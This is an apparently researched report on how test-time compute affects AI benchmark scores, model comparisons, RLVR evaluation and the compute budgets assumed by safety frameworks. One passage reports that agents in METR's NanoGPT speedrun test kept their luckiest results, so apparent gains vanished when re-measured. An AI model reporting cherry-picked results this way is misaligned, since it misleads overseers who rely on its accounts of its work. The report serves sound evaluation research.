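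Older models stopped benefiting from extra tokens, while some newer ones keep improving. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that the difference depends on how much compute a model used per task during training. A model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on any training task may learn to use up to 100,000 tokens well and gain nothing from more. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 were like this. Another model with the same training limit might keep improving at a million or a billion tokens, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

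Under Tillman's definition, a model shows compute extrapolation if its performance continues to improve when it uses more than N compute on a task, where N is set so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used N or less. The 99% threshold prevents a few unusually long training tasks from changing the classification.

Tillman suggests two ways to measure it. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares actual gains above N with those the earlier trend would predict. If f(x) is the curve that fits the model's performance up to N, the slope p at a larger amount of compute x is the number that satisfies

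performance at x = f(N) + p · [f(x) − f(N)]

For example, p is 0.5 if a model scores 50% at N and 60% at 100 times N, where the earlier trend predicted 70%. The value of p is 0 when compute beyond N adds nothing and 1 when the earlier trend continues unchanged.

The small Qwen model described earlier seems to have had a slope near zero, since it didn't improve further beyond its training limit. AISI's cyber results may show a positive slope, because it seems unlikely that developers spent much of their training compute on tasks of 50 million tokens. But this is a guess, since nobody outside the companies knows N for the leading models. Newer models could also use large budgets better because they were trained on longer tasks, which would not require any extrapolation.

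Tillman expects ceilings to be higher on tasks where a model can easily recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics and cyber tasks, and thinks extrapolation will spread to other areas as models get better at judging their own progress. If that is right, a plateau measured on one model may not hold for its successor. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving as they approached 10 million tokens.

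## How can an elicitation gain be told apart from a better model?

Suppose a company's new model scores 70% on a benchmark where its previous model scored 40%. Part of the 30-point gain may come from a larger token budget, and newer models often make better use of large budgets. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the budget, an evaluator has to run both models with both budgets on the same questions.

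### Two models under two protocols

Suppose the four runs give these scores.

| | Low budget | High budget | Gain from the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| New model | 48% | 70% | 22 points |
| Gain from the model | 8 points | 20 points | |

The 30-point rise compares the old model at the low budget with the new model at the high budget. At equal budgets, the new model leads by only 8 points (low) or 20 points (high). The larger budget adds 10 points to the old model's score and 22 to the new model's. Statisticians call the difference between these gains the interaction:

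(70 − 48) − (50 − 40) = 12 points

The total rise is therefore 8 + 10 + 12 = 30 points. The 12 points appear only when the new model and the larger budget are combined, so any rule for dividing them is arbitrary. An analyst who changes the model first will attribute 8 points to the model and 22 to the budget, while one who changes the budget first will attribute 20 to the model and 10 to the budget. Averaging the two orders gives 14 for the model and 16 for the budget, but switching models would not produce a 14-point gain at either budget. Evaluators should publish all four scores and leave the split to readers, who know their own budgets.

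The interaction remains on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), where the larger budget adds 0.41 to the old model's score and 0.93 to the new model's. It therefore doesn't come only from the percentage scale, where some interactions appear just because a score near 100% has little room to rise.

The interaction is also harder to measure than a single score, because it combines the random error in four scores. If each run used a different set of 200 questions, the interaction's standard error would be about 7 points, so a 12-point interaction could still be due to chance. The estimate is more precise if all four runs use the same questions and each run is repeated several times.

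Each model also needs a setup that works well with it. If the scaffold suits only the new model's way of calling tools, the old model will score too low and the new model will look better than it is. McFadyen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using one simple scaffold. They also tested a range of budgets, which let them separate reach, reliability and efficiency.

### Equal spending and equal scores

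With full capability curves, evaluators can compare models in more ways than at two budgets. METR reviewed the options in its July 2026 note on metrics. Let s(x) be a model's score when it may spend x, and let s⁻¹(y) be the least it must spend to reach the score y. Then two basic measures are

gain at equal spending = s_new(x) − s_old(x)

spending ratio at equal score = s_old⁻¹(y) / s_new⁻¹(y)

Suppose the low budget in the example is 1 million tokens, the high budget is 10 million, and both models' scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget. The old model then needs 10 million tokens to reach 50%, while the new model needs about 1.2 million, roughly an eighth as many. To reach 70%, the old model would need a billion tokens if its trend continued, 100 times as many as the new model needs.

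If the new model differed only in efficiency, this ratio would be the same at every score. Here it grows from 8 to 100, so the improvement is not only in efficiency. METR thinks real models may follow a similar pattern, with new generations reaching scores that their predecessors could hardly have reached however much was spent. The ratio then has no finite value, and only the comparison at equal spending still works.

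Tokens are a poor unit for these comparisons when one model costs more per token than another. Dollars are better if they cover the cost of everything the agent uses, including any experiments it runs.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and accuracy in one figure. If an attempt at a problem costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, then the expected cost of a correct answer is

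v = C / R

because independent attempts take 1/R tries on average. The formula assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer and stop there.

Erol and colleagues calculate v for each problem separately, which can give a very different result from using the average success rate. If each attempt costs $1 and a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, the expected costs of a correct solution are $1.11 and $100, or about $51 on average. Dividing $1 by the average success rate would give only $2.20. If an expert charges $20 per problem, it is cheapest to use the model for the easy problem and the expert for the hard one, at an average of $10.56. Erol and colleagues call this minimum the frontier cost-of-pass. On AIME 2024 it was $14.01 per problem when the only options were GPT-4o and an expert, and $2.03 when o3-mini replaced GPT-4o.

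They found that voting and self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answer, rarely justified their cost for models from 2024 and early 2025. Most of the savings came from better models. However, the measure puts voting at a disadvantage, because a vote over eight samples costs eight times as much as one attempt and so lowers v only if it makes a correct answer more than eight times as likely. A user who can't check answers may still have good reason to pay for a vote.

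### Comparing with human spending

METR's note also covers measures that use people as the yardstick. Let s_A be the agent's curve and s_H the curve for people, with spending in the same unit. The main measures are

human-equivalent spending = s_H⁻¹(s_A(x))

expenditure horizon = the largest x at which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

expenditure saving = the largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x

Human-equivalent spending is what it would cost people to match the agent's score. The expenditure horizon is the budget beyond which people achieve more for the same money, and it has no finite value if the agent is better at every budget.

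METR (2026) tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then ran agents starting from a recent record and estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%.

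The apparent improvements by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured their final programs again. Training times vary from run to run, and the agents had kept the luckiest results. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The test left out newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

These horizons still depend on the protocol. METR's setup gave the agents constant access to expensive hardware, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better setup to cut costs but probably not to raise the largest speedup. An evaluator would need to run the older and newer models in the same setup before crediting a longer horizon to the newer model.

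### Spending more or doing larger tasks

Comparing models at equal spending can be unfair when they can handle tasks of different sizes. In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt therefore compares an AI's cost with the cost of having a person do the same task.

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and an old model can do one-hour tasks for $5, or 5% of the human cost. One new model does ten-hour tasks for $50. Its cost per task is ten times as high, but still 5% of the human cost. Another new model does two-hour tasks for $100, which is 50% of the human cost. Only the two-hour model achieved its progress by spending more relative to the human cost. That can't continue for much longer, because another tenfold rise in that share would make the model five times as expensive as a person. Progress like the ten-hour model's could continue without making AI uncompetitive.

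Greenblatt expects an AI's costs to rise roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, after which extra spending helps less and less. Better models move that point towards longer tasks. If a new model can do longer tasks at the same share of human cost, Greenblatt counts that as better capability rather than inference scaling. By this standard, Greenblatt suspects most progress in 2025 came from better capability, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

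The post's graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the idea without testing it. AISI's token counts offer some support for it, because longer tasks did not need more tokens per hour of human work. A commenter on the post suggests testing it more directly by checking whether the cost per task is doubling faster than the length of the tasks models can complete.

For a two-by-two comparison, an evaluator could set each task's budget as a percentage of the cost of paying a human to do it, say 5% and 50%, instead of using one token limit for every task. A limit that is ample for a ten-minute task may be too low for any model to finish a ten-hour one.

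### Gains measured in training compute

An earlier approach converted elicitation gains into the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
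2. Measure its score p* with the enhancement, such as a better prompt or a tool.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would produce the score p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues mostly derived minimum values for the gain from other groups' results, and ran no experiments themselves. For example, Toolformer, a small model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing it more than 20-fold.

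| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

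InstructGPT's results show why a single figure can be misleading. Extra training compute tends to improve a model at almost everything, but many enhancements help with only one kind of task. Davidson and colleagues also note that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more. This is the same kind of interaction as in the two-by-two example, so a gain measured on one model may not apply to the next.

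METR (2024) compared how much the developer's training and an outside evaluator's efforts each improved the performance of a single base model. It tested successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks, leaving out GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably had a different base. With a basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of tasks and the June 2023 version on 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, along with a reward model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. These additions raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

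METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of OpenAI's training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It may also understate what outsiders could achieve, since METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service.

Both studies predate reasoning models. Developers now train models to reason step by step without being asked, so a gain that Davidson and colleagues credited to the prompt now comes from training. Models can also make use of larger token budgets. METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while the models in AISI's cyber tests were still improving at 50 million. The small gain METR found in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what elicitation can add today.

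### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

OpenAI's training changed GPT-4's weights, so the June 2023 version was a new model. It may still have gained most of its 25 points by showing abilities that the raw model already had. Researchers disagree about whether the gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, also come mostly from existing abilities. Part of the skill of many reasoning models comes from RLVR.

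Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare RLVR models with their base models. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

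A simple case shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20. Pass@1 then rises from 10% to 72%, but pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 80%.

Yue and colleagues found that the base model could also solve almost every AIME problem that the RLVR-trained model solved. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's written solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely but doesn't create new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the score at every k, so they think it does expand what a model can solve.

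### When a lucky guess counts as a solution

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky answers, and proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

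They also explain why rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. Suppose a share c of attempts use correct reasoning. These reach the right answer with probability α, and the others with a lower probability β. The average reward is cα + (1 − c)β, so correct reasoning earns (1 − c)(α − β) more than average, and training reinforces it. This argument shows how RLVR can make good reasoning more common if some attempts already succeed. It doesn't show how RLVR could produce reasoning that the base model never samples.

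At large k, guessing can seriously inflate pass@k even on tests that aren't multiple choice. A program that picks one of AIME's 1,000 possible answers at random on each attempt would score 12% on pass@128 and 64% on pass@1,024. A high pass@1,024 on AIME is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model can solve the problems.

The number of correct answers is more informative than whether there was at least one. If each random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, about two of 2,048 guesses would be right on average, and the chance of ten or more is below 1 in 10,000. But models favour plausible numbers, which may be right much more often than random guesses, so someone still has to check the reasoning.

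Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions. The base model gave at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K questions that it rarely got right, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. They saw the same crossing on programming tasks, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. These checks make it unlikely that luck explains the whole result, but they cover few hard problems. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but with a fallible judge. If the judge rejected sound but untidy reasoning from the base model, it would have favoured the trained one.

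So pass@k can show that a model sometimes produces a correct solution, provided that guessing is very unlikely to succeed or somebody has checked the reasoning. It can't show that the model would recognise the solution as correct, and k failures don't prove that the model lacks the ability.

### Which crossings are real?

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the crossings could be due to chance. Yang counted a crossing as confirmed only if there was strong evidence that the trained model led at a small k and trailed at a larger k, with both models tested on the same problems. Of nine public RLVR models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one passed. It passed narrowly and failed after a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models, and all four showed a visible crossing, so the analysis weakens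 the evidence for the crossings but doesn't show that they were false. Yang estimates that one of the tests had only a 21% chance of detecting a real loss.

The token limit could change which model scored higher. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR stayed ahead of the base model it was trained from at every k tested, but 31% of the base model's answers hit the limit, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's. With 32,000 tokens, far fewer answers were cut short, and the base model overtook DeepScaleR on the same problems.

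Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored above its base model.

| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Crossing confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
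| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

For DeepScaleR, training and extra attempts partly substitute for each other. With extra attempts, its 7.6-point lead becomes a 2.0-point deficit, an interaction of −9.6 points. In the two-by-two example, the interaction was positive because the new model gained more from the larger budget.

The deficit comes from a small group of problems. The base model solved 33 problems at least once that DeepScaleR never solved in 128 attempts. The totals imply that DeepScaleR solved about 12 problems that the base model never solved. Some of these changes are probably luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail all of the next 128 about 37% of the time. Others are clearly real: ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts, and after training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other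 never.

On the lost problems, the trained models usually finished their reasoning and often repeated the same wrong answer. Yang also gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, and it still reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

In a controlled experiment, Yang trained one small base model in several ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell behind the base model once each model had more than roughly 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, a difference that could be due to chance for any one version. A version trained on written solutions improved less than the GRPO versions on a single attempt (pass@1), but it still solved 24 more problems than the base model at 4,096 attempts.

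GRPO also reduced the average number of different answers per problem from 18 to about 4. A base model that gives more varied answers has more chances to reach a correct one by luck, which supports Wen and colleagues' objection. But variety can't be the whole explanation, since the version trained on written solutions did better than the base model while giving fewer different answers.

Two other papers examine whether such losses are inevitable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models RLVR as shifting probability between strategies that many problems share. If each strategy works only for certain problems, any update that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem harder to solve. The theory requires the curves to cross only if the losses reach the hardest problems, so it is compatible with the 7B models that showed no clear loss. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026)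 finds that the losses concentrate on problems the base model rarely solves. Its remedy preserves many of these rare solutions by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems.

The evidence suggests that, in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, RLVR mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce. It also lets them solve a few new problems and can stop them from solving others. These results don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correct answers greatly improved a model on logic puzzles that it could rarely solve before. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or training on tasks with many steps, might create new abilities.

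### One prompt with two reasoning budgets

The two-by-two design also works when both changes are to the protocol. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied LLM judges that check AI-written medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. Each test pair is a complete note and a copy with a fact missing. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed copy lower, so random guessing would give 0.5.

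The prompt optimiser GEPA had produced a long prompt with instructions for the judge to list the important facts and then look for each one in the note. This prompt scored 0.546 with reasoning off and at most 1,024 tokens for the answer. When Fox and colleagues ran the same prompt with high reasoning effort and up to 12,000 tokens, the score rose to 0.669. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.059 to 0.189. Because the prompt didn't change, its wording can't explain the difference.

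A carefully hand-written prompt gained only 0.013 from the same change, from 0.635 to about 0.648. It was clearly ahead at the low budget, but the optimised prompt had a small lead at the high budget that could be chance. An evaluator who compared the two only at the low budget would have discarded the optimised prompt, even though it works at least as well with more reasoning. GEPA also tested its candidates at the low budget, so it may have rejected other good prompts for the same reason.

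Fox and colleagues point out that they gave the larger budget to a prompt they had already selected, rather than repeating the search with that budget, which might have selected a different prompt. They also built a pipeline that lists and checks the facts in separate steps. In a small test, extra reasoning didn't help the pipeline (0.828 without, 0.813 with), probably because the separate steps already did what the single prompt needed the extra tokens to do.

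### Training during the test

Methods such as TTRL change a model's weights during the test, so the resulting score could describe either the original model or the model together with the training procedure.

For choosing a product or comparing training methods, it makes more sense to credit the score to the combination of the original weights and the test-time training. Erol and colleagues similarly define a "model" as a whole pipeline for producing answers, with its own cost and success rate. A company that buys the original weights won't get TTRL's scores unless it also runs TTRL on a suitable batch of questions. The evaluator should therefore report the score with and without the training, along with the data and cost of the training. If a new model's score includes such training, the old model needs the same training before anyone can compare them.

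The adapted score is better evidence of what someone could do with the original model. METR (2024) takes this view in its elicitation guidelines, which aim to measure the abilities that a plausible amount of further work, including fine-tuning, could bring out. A person who has the weights can change them, and so can obtain an ability that appears after a few hours of cheap training. If the developer keeps the weights private, the same reasoning applies only to changes that outsiders can make through its service, unless somebody steals the weights.

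Taken too far, this view would credit a model with anything that enough training could teach it. Running the same procedure on several models helps set a limit. If weak and strong models all end up with the same high score, the ability probably comes from the procedure and its data. TTRL, however, tripled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 but didn't help Mistral-Nemo. Since the procedure could not produce the higher score on its own, much of the ability must have come from the Qwen model.

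## What compute should safety evaluations assume and report?

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether it could help someone do serious harm. The answer depends partly on how much that person would spend on running it, so the evaluator has to choose a budget that reflects that spending.

### A budget for each question

An ordinary user asks once, at a standard effort setting, and receives one answer. To measure what this user gets, an evaluator should keep the product's normal limits and score only the model's final answer.

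A well-funded attacker can write a better scaffold, let the model run for weeks and restart it a hundred times. If the attacker can recognise a success, as people usually can when they break into a computer, evaluations should count every success. Scores at low budgets matter too because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they show what people with little money could do with the model.

A study of how fast models improve needs to test every model with the same protocol and the same wide range of compute budgets. The top of that range can be lower than an attacker's budget, but if it is too low, the study may miss much of the progress.

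Evaluators can roughly estimate the minimum token budget they should allow from how long the tasks take a person. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work.

### A rising curve gives a lower bound

If a model's score is still rising when the compute budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. This matters most when a developer has set a threshold in advance, such as a success rate that triggers stronger safeguards.

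AISI notes that a rise like the one in its example, from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, could push a model's score past a threshold. Suppose extra safeguards are required at 20%, and the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. The model would then reach the threshold at about 14 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would give 17.5%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model was safe to release without the extra safeguards.

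A score above the threshold is good evidence that the model has crossed it, provided that the test used no more compute than the attacker could and that luck, leaked answers or unrealistic feedback didn't inflate the score. A score below the threshold is reassuring only if the test used as much compute as the attacker could, or if the score had clearly stopped rising with more compute before that point.

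### The cheapest place to stop

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, it falls as the budget grows and then rises again. When the budget is very small, nearly all the money goes on attempts that stop too early, and when it is very large, much of the money goes on continuing attempts that went wrong much earlier.

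The following invented example has 100 attempts at one task, with tokens costing $1 per million. An attempt ends when it succeeds, and for simplicity each success comes just as the attempt reaches one of the caps.

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 5 million | 20 | $496 | $25 |
| 10 million | 45 | $896 | $20 |
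| 50 million | 60 | $3,096 | $52 |

An attacker who can freely start again spends less per success by stopping each attempt at 10 million tokens. Raising the cap to 50 million brings 15 more successes at about $147 each, while new attempts at the lower cap would bring them for $20 each. This doesn't hold for tasks that the model never solves within 10 million tokens, about 8% of AISI's set, or for an attacker who gets only one chance because a failed attempt would alert the victim.

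AISI suggests using the low point of the curve to choose a budget. That works well for estimating how much compute a success takes, but an evaluator who stops at that budget may underestimate the most a model can do.

Evaluators can usually afford a single attempt. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average, with a cap of 50 million tokens. Irregular's attempts of up to 1,000 turns cost less than $1 on easier tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 at $10 per attempt, but $923,000 at $2,600 per attempt, the price of Epoch AI's 19-day programming run.

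### Has the curve flattened?

As a formula, McFadyen and colleagues' test for a flat curve uses the slope over the last doubling of the budget. If s(B) is the score in per cent at the largest budget B, the slope per tenfold increase is

g = [s(B) − s(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The curve counts as flat if g is below 1, which means a rise of less than 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling.

Few benchmarks are large enough to measure so small a rise. With ten attempts at each of the twelve FrontierMath problems in their study, one late success adds 0.83 points and makes g about 2.8. Even if all 120 attempts were independent, zero late successes would still be compatible with a true rise of up to 2.5 points, or a g of about 8.

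A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber exercise, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute no longer lets a model solve additional tasks.

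### Forecasting from cheaper runs

An evaluator who can't run the full token budget can extrapolate from scores at smaller budgets. For example, a model that scores 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% with 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens gains five points per doubling, so a straight line gives a forecast of 50% at 64 million tokens. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the forecast has a standard error of about 4 points and a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 58%. At about a billion tokens, the forecast is 70%, with a standard error of nearly 8 points.

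In practice the uncertainty is greater, because these intervals assume that the line stays straight, and the model might stay at 35% beyond 8 million tokens. The errors also aren't independent if all four scores come from the same attempts, so it is better to calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole tasks and refitting the line.

AISI is developing forecasting methods but still lists their accuracy as an open question. Evaluators could test a forecast by running a random sample of the tasks at the full compute budget. If the sample scores well above the forecast, a safety decision shouldn't rely on the lower-compute runs.

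### Noam Brown's proposals

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote an essay on these problems in June 2026 and discussed it in a podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). He started with the release of GPT-5.5, which beat GPT-5.4 by only a few points on some tests in the usual table of benchmark scores. But GPT-5.4 reasons for much longer at maximum settings, and Brown says GPT-5.5 is far ahead when both models get the same amount of compute.

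Brown proposes that developers either set a budget for each benchmark or plot the score against tokens, cost or time. Developers should evaluate systems that combine several models the same way, because a vote among five models may do no better than one model with five times the budget. Where the full budget is impractical, Brown suggests testing up to a smaller budget and projecting the scores beyond it.

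Brown argues that companies' safety policies mostly don't specify the compute budget at which to test for dangerous abilities, partly because many were written when extra compute made little difference. Brown's talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, also called for these policies to account for realistic high-compute use.

The most serious practical objection is delay. As Brown acknowledges, the only way to be sure what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month. Companies release new models every two or three months and are under competitive pressure not to wait. Running many attempts in parallel doesn't shorten the longest one. A developer could continue the test after release and tighten its safeguards if the results are worrying, but only if it still controls access to the model, which it gives up by publishing the weights.

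Brown uses the unit distance conjecture in geometry to answer the objection that hardly anyone would spend so much. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Other people then got the disproof from GPT-5.5, which was already public, by having it list possible approaches and steering it towards a promising one. Brown guesses that a general scaffold could have done the same for between $1,000 and $100,000. This estimate is rough, and the people who steered GPT-5.5 already knew that a disproof existed, but a criminal group or a government could easily afford even $100,000.

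Large compute budgets are also unnecessary for tests of recall, such as Brown's example of Abraham Lincoln's date of birth. Evaluators could use short runs to find such tests and save the long runs for tasks where scores keep rising with more compute.

### Budgets that soon become cheap

A budget that looks unrealistic when a model is released may soon become realistic. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. At the median rate, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost $200 in a year and $4 in two.

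Price per token can be misleading because some models need more tokens than others for the same work. Ruiloba Portilla therefore also estimates the cost of running Artificial Analysis's whole Intelligence Index. At a given score, this cost falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or by a factor of 27 using a weighted average that leaves out one outlying score level.

These figures describe the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is often a newer model, so they don't mean that a particular model becomes 50 times cheaper to run each year. For a decision about one model, the evaluator needs to forecast that model's running cost. The broader trend matters more for society's preparations, because if one model can do something dangerous for $10,000, others may soon do it for much less.

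### What the safety frameworks require

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Its evaluators use the highest-capability system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the evaluators should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability. But the framework's main text sets no budget in tokens or dollars, so two teams could both use the highest settings and stop their agents at very different points.

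OpenAI (2026) says that this framework remains the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements, repeats the point about lower bounds and adds safety margins. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It took a similar position in August 2026, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. Such a margin partly makes up for the missing compute budget, but outsiders can't judge whether it is large enough without seeing how the score changes with compute.

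The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is looser, and its main text doesn't set an elicitation method or a compute budget. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe.

Some of Anthropic's thresholds do imply a level of spending. The one for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars. A test with a budget of $10 per attempt would provide little evidence of what such a team could do with a model. One way for models to meet the threshold for automated AI research is to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five of the human cost. A system that could do the work at 20 times the human cost would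 not meet this condition, but it would if its costs fell tenfold, to twice the human cost.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists adapting test-time compute among the ways to avoid under-elicitation. Developers are also asked to match the elicitation abilities of realistic misuse actors, but they can decide how much compute to use.

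*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, proposes adding technical annexes to the Code. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and log the reasoning in high-risk applications. But one task may involve hundreds of calls, as the poster points out, so a limit per call is a weak guide to what an agent can do. A declared budget per task would be more useful. Users of models with public weights set their own limits, so a declaration can only inform them.

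### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws use the number of arithmetic operations in training, known as FLOP, to determine which models need extra scrutiny. Caparelli Piochi's poster cites thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in a US executive order that has since been revoked. If extra compute at test time can replace training compute, a model below a threshold may perform as well as one above it. The poster gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This example doesn't isolate the effect of test-time compute, because DeepSeek also trained R1 to reason.

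In his 2025 Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers what a shift to inference scaling would mean for such rules. Ruiloba Portilla summarises two of Ord's concerns. Developers could raise a deployed model's capabilities without more training by running it for longer. They could also have a model reason at length to produce high-quality training data, train a better model of similar size on it, and repeat the process.

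The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10^22, and prohibit further training of an existing model above 10^23. Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in the team's programme writing in a personal capacity, used benchmark data to test how far extra inference could undermine these limits.

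Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform equally well. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 16,000 times as much inference compute to match one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that scores level off as models use more tokens, which would probably prevent so large a substitution. The study concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful but should allow for some extra capability from inference.

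The estimate is shaky. On GPQA Diamond, models in the lower training-compute band needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. That is a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, but the post reports 1.4. The ratio in compute may be smaller than the ratio in tokens, because the model with less training is often smaller and uses less compute per token. The comparison also uses the best models in each band, which may differ in release date and training method.

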